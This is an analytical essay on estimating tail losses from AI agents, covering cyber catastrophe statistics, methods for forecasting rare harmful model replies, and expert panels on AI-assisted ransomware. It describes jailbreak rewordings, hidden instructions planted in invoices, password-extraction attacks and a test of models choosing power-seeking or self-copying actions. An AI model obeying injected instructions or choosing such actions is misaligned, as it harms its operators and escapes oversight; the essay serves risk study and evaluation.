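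The researchers offer two explanations. One is that 82% of the losses on the list fell between 1998 and 2004, and only three events of that size have happened since. Three is still more than the curve predicts, but with a probability of about 4.5%, it is no longer implausible. The other is that victim counts are a poor guide to dollar losses. If they use CrowdStrike's $1.7 billion as the baseline instead, only one event since 2005 was ten times as large, the Storm Worm of 2007.

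The first explanation for the mismatch, that the distribution changed, may well be true, but it undermines peaks over threshold, which assumes that the distribution stays the same. If catastrophes became much rarer within a few years, they could become common again just as quickly, perhaps because companies gave agents access to their systems.

The early losses may also have been smaller than the list suggests. Johansmeyer is frank about how much judgement went into the figures. For the three most expensive events, he chose estimates that agreed with those of Mi2g, a security firm that critics had accused of spreading fear. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, he had only a range from $250 million to "several billions", so he picked $1 billion and called the result "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

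The recent figures are shaky too, and the whole extrapolation depends on the one for MOVEit. Published estimates of that loss go up to $15.8 billion, a figure reached by multiplying the number of stolen records by a standard $165. Johansmeyer rejected that method because it implied that one victim, a fairly small reinsurer called Wilton Re, had lost nearly 80% of a year's premiums without anyone noticing. His own figure of $1 billion came from private conversations with insurers, as *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* explains. That estimate seems better, but the choice matters because an event 100 times as large as MOVEit would cost $100 billion based on his figure and about $1.6 trillion based on the highest one.

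### A $200 billion loss is not the worst case

Henderson and colleagues round MOVEit up to $2 billion and conclude that a $200 billion loss should happen about once in 206 years. They describe this as an upper bound, and as massive but "by no means crippling" to the global insurance market. Five natural disasters in the past 20 years cost more than $100 billion each, two of them more than $200 billion.

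On their own curve, however, $200 billion is only the loss that an event exceeds once in 206 years. Like value at risk, it is a threshold that doesn't measure how much larger the losses beyond it can be. With an alpha of 0.74, half of the events that reach $200 billion exceed $510 billion, and 18% exceed $2 trillion.

Because alpha is below 1, the mean loss is infinite unless there is a cap on how much one event can cost. Suppose events of at least $2 billion happen once every 4.2 years, as in the table, and the cap is $200 billion. The average yearly loss from these events is then about $4.7 billion. With a cap of $2 trillion it is $9.7 billion, and with a cap of $20 trillion it is $18.7 billion. The claims can't show which cap is right, since the largest event in them cost perhaps $2 billion.

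Chen and Wang show that an infinite mean also reverses a basic rule of insurance, that spreading independent risks makes them safer. Suppose ten insurers each face an independent catastrophe risk of the same size with an alpha of 0.74, and each swaps its own risk for a tenth of the whole pool. The capital each insurer needs to cover very rare losses then rises by a factor of about 2.2, whereas with an alpha of 1.5 it would fall by more than half. Policy limits can restore the benefit of pooling.

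All of this depends on Henderson and colleagues' assumption, which they did not estimate from data, that dollar losses rise in proportion to the number of victims. The mean loss would be finite if ten times as many victims meant less than 5.5 times the loss. At five times the loss, for example, alpha for dollar losses would be 1.06.

### Does feedback limit the damage?

Henderson and colleagues reply that their power law is probably too pessimistic, because people react to a disaster while it is happening. During the 2017 NotPetya attack, companies that had not yet been hit switched off their computers as the news spread. Many forecasts of Covid infections were too high because they left out changes in behaviour. The researchers also cite evidence that the cost per stolen record falls as data thefts get larger.

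The evidence on cost per record is the most useful part of this reply because it bears directly on how the number of victims relates to dollar losses. If cost per record falls fast enough as breaches get larger, the mean loss would be finite. But the evidence comes from data thefts and may not apply to an outage in which every victim stops working.

The argument about reactions is weaker. Companies were already reacting to attacks between 2020 and 2024, so the fitted exponent includes the effect of ordinary reactions. Reactions would make the tail lighter than the fitted curve only if they grew stronger as events grew larger. That is plausible for an attack that spreads over several days, but companies have little time to react when a faulty update reaches every customer at once. NotPetya still cost about $10 billion at the time.

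Losses must have some upper limit, if only because a cyber event can't hit more companies than exist. The reassuring conclusion could therefore be correct, but only if that limit is not far above $200 billion, and every event in the claims data is less than a fiftieth of that size.

### Using cyber losses to estimate agent losses

Cyber catastrophes happen because many companies depend on the same software, and most agents similarly depend on models from a few providers. If a bad model update spreads through agents much as a bad software update spreads through computers, the sizes of shared agent failures might follow a similar distribution. This would require the number of deployments affected by one fault to vary as widely as the number of victims in a cyber event, and the cost per victim to change with event size in a similar way. Estimating how often these failures happen would still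 require data on agents.

An insurer with many agent policies could use such a curve to study accumulation risk, the risk that one event causes losses on many policies. A single firm should not use it to estimate its own losses. Both Johansmeyer and Henderson et al. left out events with only one victim, however expensive, so their data describe how many companies an event affects and their combined losses.

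The mistake would add $103 million to the value at risk of the agent in the lookalike example. That agent does 10,000 tasks a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an extreme failure costing at least $10,000. With a xi of 1, its value at risk at 99.9% was $10 million. An alpha of 0.74 corresponds to a xi of 1.35, which raises the figure to $113 million. The increase would reflect how far computer viruses and software faults spread between companies, which has almost nothing to do with how much one agent can pay out before somebody stops it.

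Some agent failures resemble cyber losses. An attacker who hijacks an agent with hidden instructions and steals data causes much the same loss as one who gets in with a stolen password. But Zhu stresses that agents can also cause large losses without any breach, through flawed reasoning, unauthorised actions or drift (a gradual change in how a model behaves). An agent might misread a contract and order ten times too much stock, using only the access its owner gave it. Cyber claims contain few losses of this kind. Of the four recent catastrophes, only CrowdStrike had no attacker, and it was a software crash that everyone noticed immediately.

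Agent losses may also be harder to undo. In War on the Rocks, Johansmeyer argues that reversibility naturally limits cyber catastrophes, because restoring computers is easier than repairing tens of thousands of buildings after a hurricane. This applies when an agent damages files that have good backups, but not when it sends money to a thief or signs a bad contract, since the firm then needs someone else's cooperation to reverse the action.

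The study's first step, grouping claims into events, would be harder for losses caused by agents. The Gemini model could connect claims because their descriptions mentioned MOVEit or CrowdStrike. If a model update made the agents at 1,000 firms slightly more willing to approve inflated invoices, some firms would never notice, and the others would probably report ordinary invoice fraud. The insurer would then record hundreds of small losses as separate events and no catastrophe.

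## Forecasting a model's worst response from a small test

Insurance claims only record failures that have already happened. A developer can look for others by testing a model before release, but a typical test uses hundreds or thousands of inputs, while a popular model receives billions after release. ChatGPT reportedly gets over 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). If one message in a million led to a harmful reply, ChatGPT would give about 2,500 of them a day, but a test of 1,000 messages would have a 99.9% chance of finding none.

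By the rule of three, a test of that size in which nothing goes wrong shows only that fewer than 3 in 1,000 messages lead to harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to learn more from such a test. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they ran their experiments on its Claude models.

### How close each query comes to failing

A language model's output is partly random, so it can refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. One query might have a 1 in 100 chance of a harmful reply and another a 1 in a billion chance, but an ordinary test will probably record a refusal for both and miss the difference.

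Such hidden failures are common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small, safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it chose the most likely word at each step. When the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

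Accurately estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 this way takes about a million replies. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided generating that many by choosing one harmful sentence for each topic and calculating the probability that the model would produce exactly that sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. This method leaves out every other wording of the same answer, so it can greatly understate the chance of a harmful reply.

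Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model gives any harmful reply. They alter the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, collect replies from the altered model, and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered model. If the altered model gives a certain harmful reply 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a reply. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

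Liu and colleagues don't alter the model. They pause it partway through many replies, make extra copies of the ones that seem to be heading towards a harmful answer, and divide the statistical weight among the copies so that the estimate stays unbiased. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents a model usually doesn't have.

### Extending a straight line

The forecast starts by converting each query's elicitation probability p to a score, using natural logarithms:

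psi = −ln(−ln p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. The analyst takes the ten highest scores in the test and plots each against the logarithm of S, the share of queries that score at least that high. In a test of 1,000 queries, S is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth highest. Ordinary least squares then gives the line

ln S = a × psi + b

where a is negative because high scores are rare. For the score that one query in n reaches, S is 1/n, so the forecast is

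psi(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

and the corresponding probability is e^(−e^(−psi(n))).

Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method. According to extreme value theory, the largest values from many distributions approach a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line on this plot. The researchers had no proof that elicitation scores come from one of those distributions, so experiments are needed to test whether the scores follow the line.

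In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, the tenth highest is 1 in a million, and the eight between them lie on the line through those two points. The line's slope a is then −5.68 and its intercept b is −19.5.

| Share of queries at least this risky | Where the figure comes from | Score | Chance of a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Tenth-highest query in the test | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
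| 1 in 1,000 | Highest query in the test | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Forecast | −1.81 | 1 in 464 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Forecast | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |

The worst-query risk, which is the chance that the riskiest of 100,000 queries produces a harmful reply, should therefore be about 1 in 60. The aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one harmful reply when the model answers each of the 100,000 queries once, is about 12%. A third measure, the behaviour frequency, is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%.

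The same line also implies an average of about 13 harmful replies a year at ten million queries a year, which could serve as lambda in the compound Poisson model. About nine-tenths of those replies would come from queries riskier than any in the test, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the extrapolation. If the riskiest query in the test had a 1 in 100,000 probability of producing a harmful reply and the line ran through that point instead, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries would drop from 1 in 60 to about 1 in 3,000.

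### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries designed to extract harmful information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They split these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. From the test sets, they forecast the highest elicitation probability in each deployment set, then compared the forecast with the actual value. They repeated this on four Claude models.

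They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, which is equivalent to assuming that −ln p is lognormally distributed. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Queries in the test | Gumbel-tail error | Lognormal error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
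| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

More test queries helped the Gumbel-tail method but barely helped the lognormal method, whose fit depends mostly on ordinary queries. The lognormal forecast was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail forecast. For a safety decision, that difference may matter more than the average error, because a forecast that is too low makes a dangerous model look acceptable.

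The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives a higher figure of 86%, which applies to forecasts from about 900 queries to 90,000. The average error over all test sizes was 1.7 powers of ten, so if 72% of forecasts were off by at most one power of ten, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average, or over a thousandfold.

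The results for the largest deployments also come from few independent trials. Each substance had 100,000 queries, which allowed only one split into test and deployment sets when the deployment had 50,000 queries or more.

In a smaller experiment with a more realistic measure of harm, Jones and colleagues drew 100 or 500 replies to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. Their worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when they assumed that the riskiest query in the test would remain the riskiest in deployment. The errors were probably smaller than in the main experiment because this one covered only queries that produced the term often enough for it to appear in a few hundred replies, and its deployments had at most 10,000 queries.

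In an experiment closer to an agent's decisions, they wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for a model, such as those for a sales or medical assistant, and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which would increase its power, keep it running or copy it elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of choosing the bad action was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the lognormal. When no instructions in the small test had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a forecast is most needed, the errors were 14 and 18 points. The researchers warn that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

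Angell and colleagues used their estimates for whole replies to predict the worst case on new queries, and the predictions were close. However, they had only 2.3 times as many new queries as test queries, and both sets contained rewordings of the same requests. Forecasting from a thousand queries to a billion is much harder, and nobody can check such a forecast before release.

### Three sources of error

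In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on 85,601 English prompts labeled as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. They measured risk as the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word.

With tests of 44 prompts, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the actual highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Both extremes came from Google's Gemma 3 models, and the error did not steadily rise or fall with model size. The smallest test in the earlier study had more than twice as many prompts, so some of the gap may come from the small sample.

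They split the forecast error into three parts. The first is noise from random sampling. The method treats the highest score in a test of 1,000 as a 1-in-1,000 score, but there is an 18% chance that it is rarer than 1 in 5,000. When the method fits a line through ten points, this noise tends to make forecasts too high, which may help explain why only 34% of the earlier forecasts were too low.

A curved tail causes a second error. The forecast is too low if the risk of the worst queries rises faster than the line, and too high if it levels off. The direction of the error can change with the size of the test. On a similar offensive-word score for one small model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, close to right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000. A firm therefore can't correct the method by always adding the same safety margin.

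The third error, and the most dangerous for an agent, occurs when deployment includes a rare type of input that the test lacks. Suppose 1 in 10,000 invoices contains hidden instructions from a fraudster. A test of 1,000 invoices has a 90% chance of containing none, while an agent that processes 100,000 a year will meet about ten. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores come only from honest invoices, and the resulting line can miss the fraud even if it is perfectly straight.

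A more sophisticated curve can't solve this problem if the scores on honest invoices contain no information about the fraudulent ones. The tester could deliberately include more suspicious inputs and then correct for how rare they are, but would first have to think of the right type of input. Schwarzer and Niekum also object that causing many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test. That is a good reason not to experiment on a live payment system, but a much weaker objection to tests in which the agent works with fake accounts.

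### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the straight line fits. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test and a large deployment. They forecast the deployment's highest scores from the test, measure the squared error and adjust the model to reduce it.

A model can also become more predictable by getting worse. In one trial without a safeguard against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks the part of each adjustment that would raise an input's risk score.

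They tested it in two artificial settings. In the first, a language model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. In the second, an agent had to cross a small grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps, and its risk score was the reward it lost compared with the best possible route. The table shows the factor by which each approach reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords or grids. "Correction" means adjusting the forecasts with a formula fitted to past errors, without changing the model.

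| Approach | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Training for forecastable tails | about 60 | 14 |
| Training to reduce risk or raise reward directly | below 6 | 15 |
| Correction only | below 6 | 6 |
| Forecastable tails plus correction | about 75 | 52 |
| Direct training plus correction | below 6 | 26 |

In the password game, training cut the forecasts' squared error, measured in powers of ten, from 3.08 to 0.07. A typical forecast was therefore off by a factor of about 57 before training and less than 2 afterwards. On the grid, training directly for reward did just as well until the researchers added the correction.

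The training also cut the highest chance of leaking a password by about 40 powers of ten. At that level, an error of a factor of two or even a thousand hardly matters to anyone using the model. So the practical benefit in the password game came mostly from lowering the risk, and direct training lowered it about as much.

Both settings were built to make the original forecast fail. Each password had 935 prompts for evaluation, three of which were unusually strong attacks. A random test of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of the three, while the other 891 prompts almost always included at least one. The training set contained the same types of attack, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work on a type missing from that set.

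The first attempt on toxic user prompts failed because the models stopped giving usable replies and mostly produced asterisks. Forecasts improved, but such output is easy to predict. A gentler version of the training kept the replies normal and cut the squared error to about a third, with better forecasts on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

All the language models had at most 8 billion parameters. The risk score was based only on the first word or word fragment of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. The researchers checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each of several versions of one model. The original version leaked the password in 388 replies, and the version trained for forecastable tails leaked it in none.

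### What a loss estimate still needs

Like the rule of three, an elicitation probability describes how likely failures are but not what they cost. A firm would have to estimate the cost of each action separately or use a score that already includes cost.

The grid experiment shows that a score can measure the size of a failure, since its score counts lost reward. Schwarzer and Niekum note that a Pareto tail is not straight on the plot the method uses. If a firm put dollar losses with such a tail directly into the method, the forecast for a much larger deployment would tend to be too low. Taking the logarithm of each loss first would straighten the tail, but its slope would still be uncertain.

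Agents also take many actions in a row. If each of 200 steps had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake, the whole task would have about a 2% chance of at least one. But the steps are not independent, because an agent that misreads a supplier's name at step 3 may carry the error through to the payment or may catch it at step 50. The firm therefore needs to estimate the failure probability of the whole task, but running a long task thousands of times is expensive.

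Angell and colleagues outline how to extend their sampling method to conversations with several turns, but they leave the experiments to future work. The extended method would need a simulated user and would multiply together one weight for every turn. If each weight could be as high as 2, the product over 20 turns could reach about a million, so a few runs might determine most of the estimate. The ten-step grid is also very different from a day of unsupervised work by an agent.

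Attackers make the forecast less useful because they don't send random queries. Jones and colleagues assume that the people seeking harmful information don't adjust their queries based on the model's replies. A fraudster who found the query with a 1 in 60 chance of success would have about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

Fraudsters can also change the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's chance of giving a harmful reply rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst rewording. Someone trying to defeat the safeguards could presumably raise the chance further.

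Inputs can change after release even without an attacker. Schwarzer and Niekum used tests that contained only the mildest type of password attack to make forecasts for deployments that contained the other types. A typical error grew from a factor of 57 to over 5,000. Training on the same mismatch reduced the squared error by a factor of about 59, but only because they already had examples of the stronger attacks. They also proved that two sets of inputs can be almost identical overall and still have very different worst cases, so a firm can't rely on a general check that new inputs resemble the old ones.

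Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probabilities in live use and updating the forecast as they change. A firm could rescore a sample of its agent's recent inputs every month and after each model update. This could reveal a growing risk before the first failure if the dangerous inputs resemble some the agent has already handled.

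## Expert panels on AI-assisted cyberattacks

Testing a model cannot show how many criminals will use it, how often they will attack or what their victims will lose, so analysts usually have to ask experts for estimates. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI and their co-authors published two papers that do this for cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

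Both papers concern people who misuse AI to attack others, not what a firm could lose through its own agent's mistakes. Their totals cover all the victims of a type of attack rather than one company. But they are rare worked examples of using experts to estimate AI risk, and most of the steps would be the same for an agent that pays invoices.

### One attack in nine stages

The researchers combined types of attacker, target and technique into scenarios, and kept nine that were realistic and likely to get worse with AI. The attackers range from amateurs who alter invoices to state agencies that steal weapon designs. In one scenario, gangs of about ten criminals break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public web application. They copy each company's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom.

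The yearly harm is the number of gangs, times the attempts per gang, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the cost of a success. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers split the attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so the probabilities multiply, as they do along one branch of a reactor event tree. The table shows their estimates if AI gave attackers no real help.

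| Stage | Most likely chance of success | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Mapping the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gathering data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Controlling the malware from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
| Sending the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
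| Encrypting files and disabling backups | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives 6.4%.

Estimating the number of gangs took more guesswork. The researchers assumed that about 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware from its makers, and that 200 of these are ten-person gangs. They estimated that 40% of the gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. That left about ten gangs, with a range of 1 to 40.

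Three calculations of attempts per gang gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and the researchers chose 200. The 350 figure came from reports that suggested about 35 successful attacks a year per gang. That is almost three times the model's result, since 200 attempts with a 6.4% chance of success give about 13 successful attacks.

A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. Victims also have a 30% chance of paying a ransom, which averages $550,000, so ransoms add an average of $165,000 per successful attack. If ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year and 6.4% succeed, at $815,000 each, the total is $104 million a year (the paper rounds the cost down and gets $102 million). As a check, the researchers scaled up the ransom income to all 700 groups and individuals and got about $600 million, compared with $813 million in reported ransom payments worldwide in 2024. This broadly supports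 the ransom estimate, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated harm.

### Asking experts what AI would change

The next step was to tie each factor to a score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Experts imagined attackers with an AI that could solve a certain task and every easier one, then estimated values such as the chance of breaking in. When a new model comes out, anyone can look up which tasks it solves and use the experts' corresponding estimates without convening another panel.

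Some of these links are weak. The researchers linked Cybench to the chance that a victim pays because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well an AI can encrypt files, though they admit that neither benchmark is a good fit. Models also don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. An agent running OpenAI's o3 had solved five BountyBench tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113, and the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

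The estimates were collected with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first investigates the question alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. The experts then discuss their estimates and reasons in a workshop and estimate again in private, and the analyst aggregates the second set of answers. Unlike the staff in the banks' scenario workshops, the experts don't have to agree on a group answer.

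The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. The work was heavy, since the ransomware scenario has ten factors with five tasks each, or 50 estimates per round. Easier questions attract bigger panels, as in *Prioritization of risks from artificial intelligence*, a late-2025 study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds.

The nine experts disagreed far more about the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the cost of an attack than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Their main disagreement about the number of gangs was whether a lack of technical skill is what keeps criminals out. Some expected AI to bring in new gangs. Others replied that it is harder to be accepted by a ransomware supplier, and that LockBit, one of the largest, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Disagreement about costs and the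 number of attacks grew as the imagined AI became more capable.

The researchers combined the answers by fitting a curve to each expert's range and linking the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which quantities depend on which and gives each one a probability distribution. Each run of their simulation then picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiplied the values.

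### Simulated experts and the rise in total harm

A human panel assessed the effects of AI only for the ransomware scenario. The researchers also had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and an intelligence analyst, for all nine scenarios. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates for costs and numbers of attacks were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps compound, the human panel estimated a much larger increase in total harm, in some cases more than ten times larger. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, and sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable AI.

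The next table shows the products of the simulated experts' most likely values, calculated as for the baseline. "2025 AI" means the best models of October 2025, and the last column assumes an AI that reliably solves every task in both benchmarks.

| | No AI | 2025 AI | Both benchmarks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
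| Cost per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Yearly harm | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |

No single factor grows dramatically, but together they multiply the harm by about 2.5 with 2025 AI and by nearly 6 in the last column. The results are uncertain, and in the full simulation with 2025 AI, the middle 90% run from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a 200-fold range.

2025 AI increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues think the reductions are partly an artefact. The simulated experts did expect AI tools to cause attackers some friction, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

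These ranges express the panel's uncertainty about the average year, so none of them is a value at risk. The $1.75 billion figure means that the panel sees a 5% chance that the average year is at least that bad, not that one year in 20 will be. The researchers accept that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, that experts find such tails hard to estimate intuitively, and that modelling them separately would be better. They made this problem worse by modelling costs with a PERT distribution, which has a fixed maximum and an average of (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. A company with $50 million in revenue that goes out of business after an attack could lose far more than a curve fitted to a range of $300,000 to $1.5 million allows.

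### Language models as panellists

IDEA is a modified form of the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, experts estimate independently, read an anonymous summary of the group's reasoning and revise their answers. Three rounds typically take three to four months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) run the whole process with language models, using five personas as the panel and another model as mediator. Fritz was also a researcher on the 2025 cyber study.

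The researchers first tested the method on numbers they could check. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a hacking benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' results and asked it to estimate the missing rate. Across three benchmarks, the estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates and were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the mean of the other agents' rates gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation disappeared on two benchmarks and was weak on the third. The panels' estimates therefore drew on prior knowledge of the models, not just patterns in the numbers.

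In an earlier study from 2025, two human panels estimated the chance that an attacker with AI help could develop working malware, and their answers differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of the human panels by 5 points, and Opus 4.1's panel differed from the same one by 12.8. On the ransomware scenario, the models' estimates were again close to the human medians for probabilities, but not always for the numbers of gangs and attempts.

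The models' ransom estimates were far too low at first. The briefing gave both a 30% chance of payment and a $550,000 average ransom, and four of the five simulated panellists on each model multiplied the two, although the question was about the ransom size when a victim pays. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median. The error was easy to fix, but they had human answers that exposed it, and a firm that used only simulated experts might never have noticed.

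The third comparison, on sea-level rise, went less well. For 2050 under strong warming, human specialists gave a median estimate of 120 millimetres from melting ice sheets, while the figure from both models was about 65. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that passing such tests doesn't validate an estimate of an event that nobody has seen. They treat accuracy on known quantities as a condition that any reliable estimator must meet, and agreement with human panels as supporting evidence, because the humans may be wrong too. The hidden benchmark scores also resembled the scores that were shown, whereas there are no comparable numbers for an attacker's chance of fooling a well-defended payment agent. An error of 5 percentage points is small for a success rate of 40%, but for an event with a yearly chance of 0.1%, it could make the estimate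 50 times too high.

Participants at a 2026 workshop had similar doubts about expert elicitation in general. They were concerned that it may not carry over to the new and highly technical questions that AI risk raises (*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026).

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Experts are often overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow. IDEA tries to reduce this by asking them for the extremes and then for their confidence in that range, rather than asking directly for a 90% range. Nobody could check whether this worked in the 2025 cyber study, because the true values are unknown. Murray and colleagues could check only whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's, as they arguably should. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

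The simulated experts in *Scalable Delphi* estimated quantities whose true values were known, and their plausible ranges contained those values in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Roger Cooke's classical model deals with overconfidence by measuring it. Alongside the real questions, experts answer seed questions, whose true values they don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn, as *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* explains. For each one, the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With q seed questions, expected shares p_1 to p_4 and actual shares s_1 to s_4, the analyst calculates

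2q × (s_1 ln(s_1/p_1) + … + s_4 ln(s_4/p_4))

An expert's calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by an informativeness score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert whose calibration score falls below a chosen cut-off gets no weight.

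Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. For the first expert, one true value falls below the expert's range, one falls above it, and four fall within it on each side of the median. That gives a calibration score of 0.83. For the second, three fall below the range, three above it, and two within it on each side of the median, which gives a score of 0.002. Informativeness changes slowly, and *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* calls a factor of two a very noticeable difference. Even if the second expert were twice as informative as the first, they would get less than 1% of the first expert's weight.

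Ten questions may be too few to justify such extreme weights. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Questions that draw on the same data provide less information than the same number of independent questions, a problem that *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) tries to correct.

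The evidence for Cooke's method looks best when the same seed questions are used to set and test the experts' weights. Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this test reused the seed questions and judged the result by Cooke's own formula. A fairer test sets the weights on some of the questions and checks them on the rest. Eggstaff and colleagues did this for every possible split in 62 studies. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise"*, which defends one use of the method, presents their results as strong support.

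Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017) reports more mixed results. On held-out questions, Cooke's weights had the better combined score in 26 of 33 studies because they were about twice as informative as equal weights, though equal weights were better calibrated. Calibration matters more for a tail estimate, because a range that is too narrow leaves out the largest losses.

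Seed questions also test only ordinary uncertainty. To show that an expert's estimates of thousand-year losses are high enough, an analyst would need 3,000 seed questions, by the rule of three, with no true value above the expert's 99.9th percentile.

### How the pooling rule changes the tail

Suppose five experts put the yearly chance that an agent loses more than $10 million at 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5% and 5%. Their mean is 1.1%, or once in 88 years, and their median is 0.1%, or once in 1,000 years. Almost 90% of the mean comes from the 5% estimate, but raising that estimate to 50% would not change the median. The mean could also be much higher than the median in published results such as *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, where the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached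 certain capabilities.

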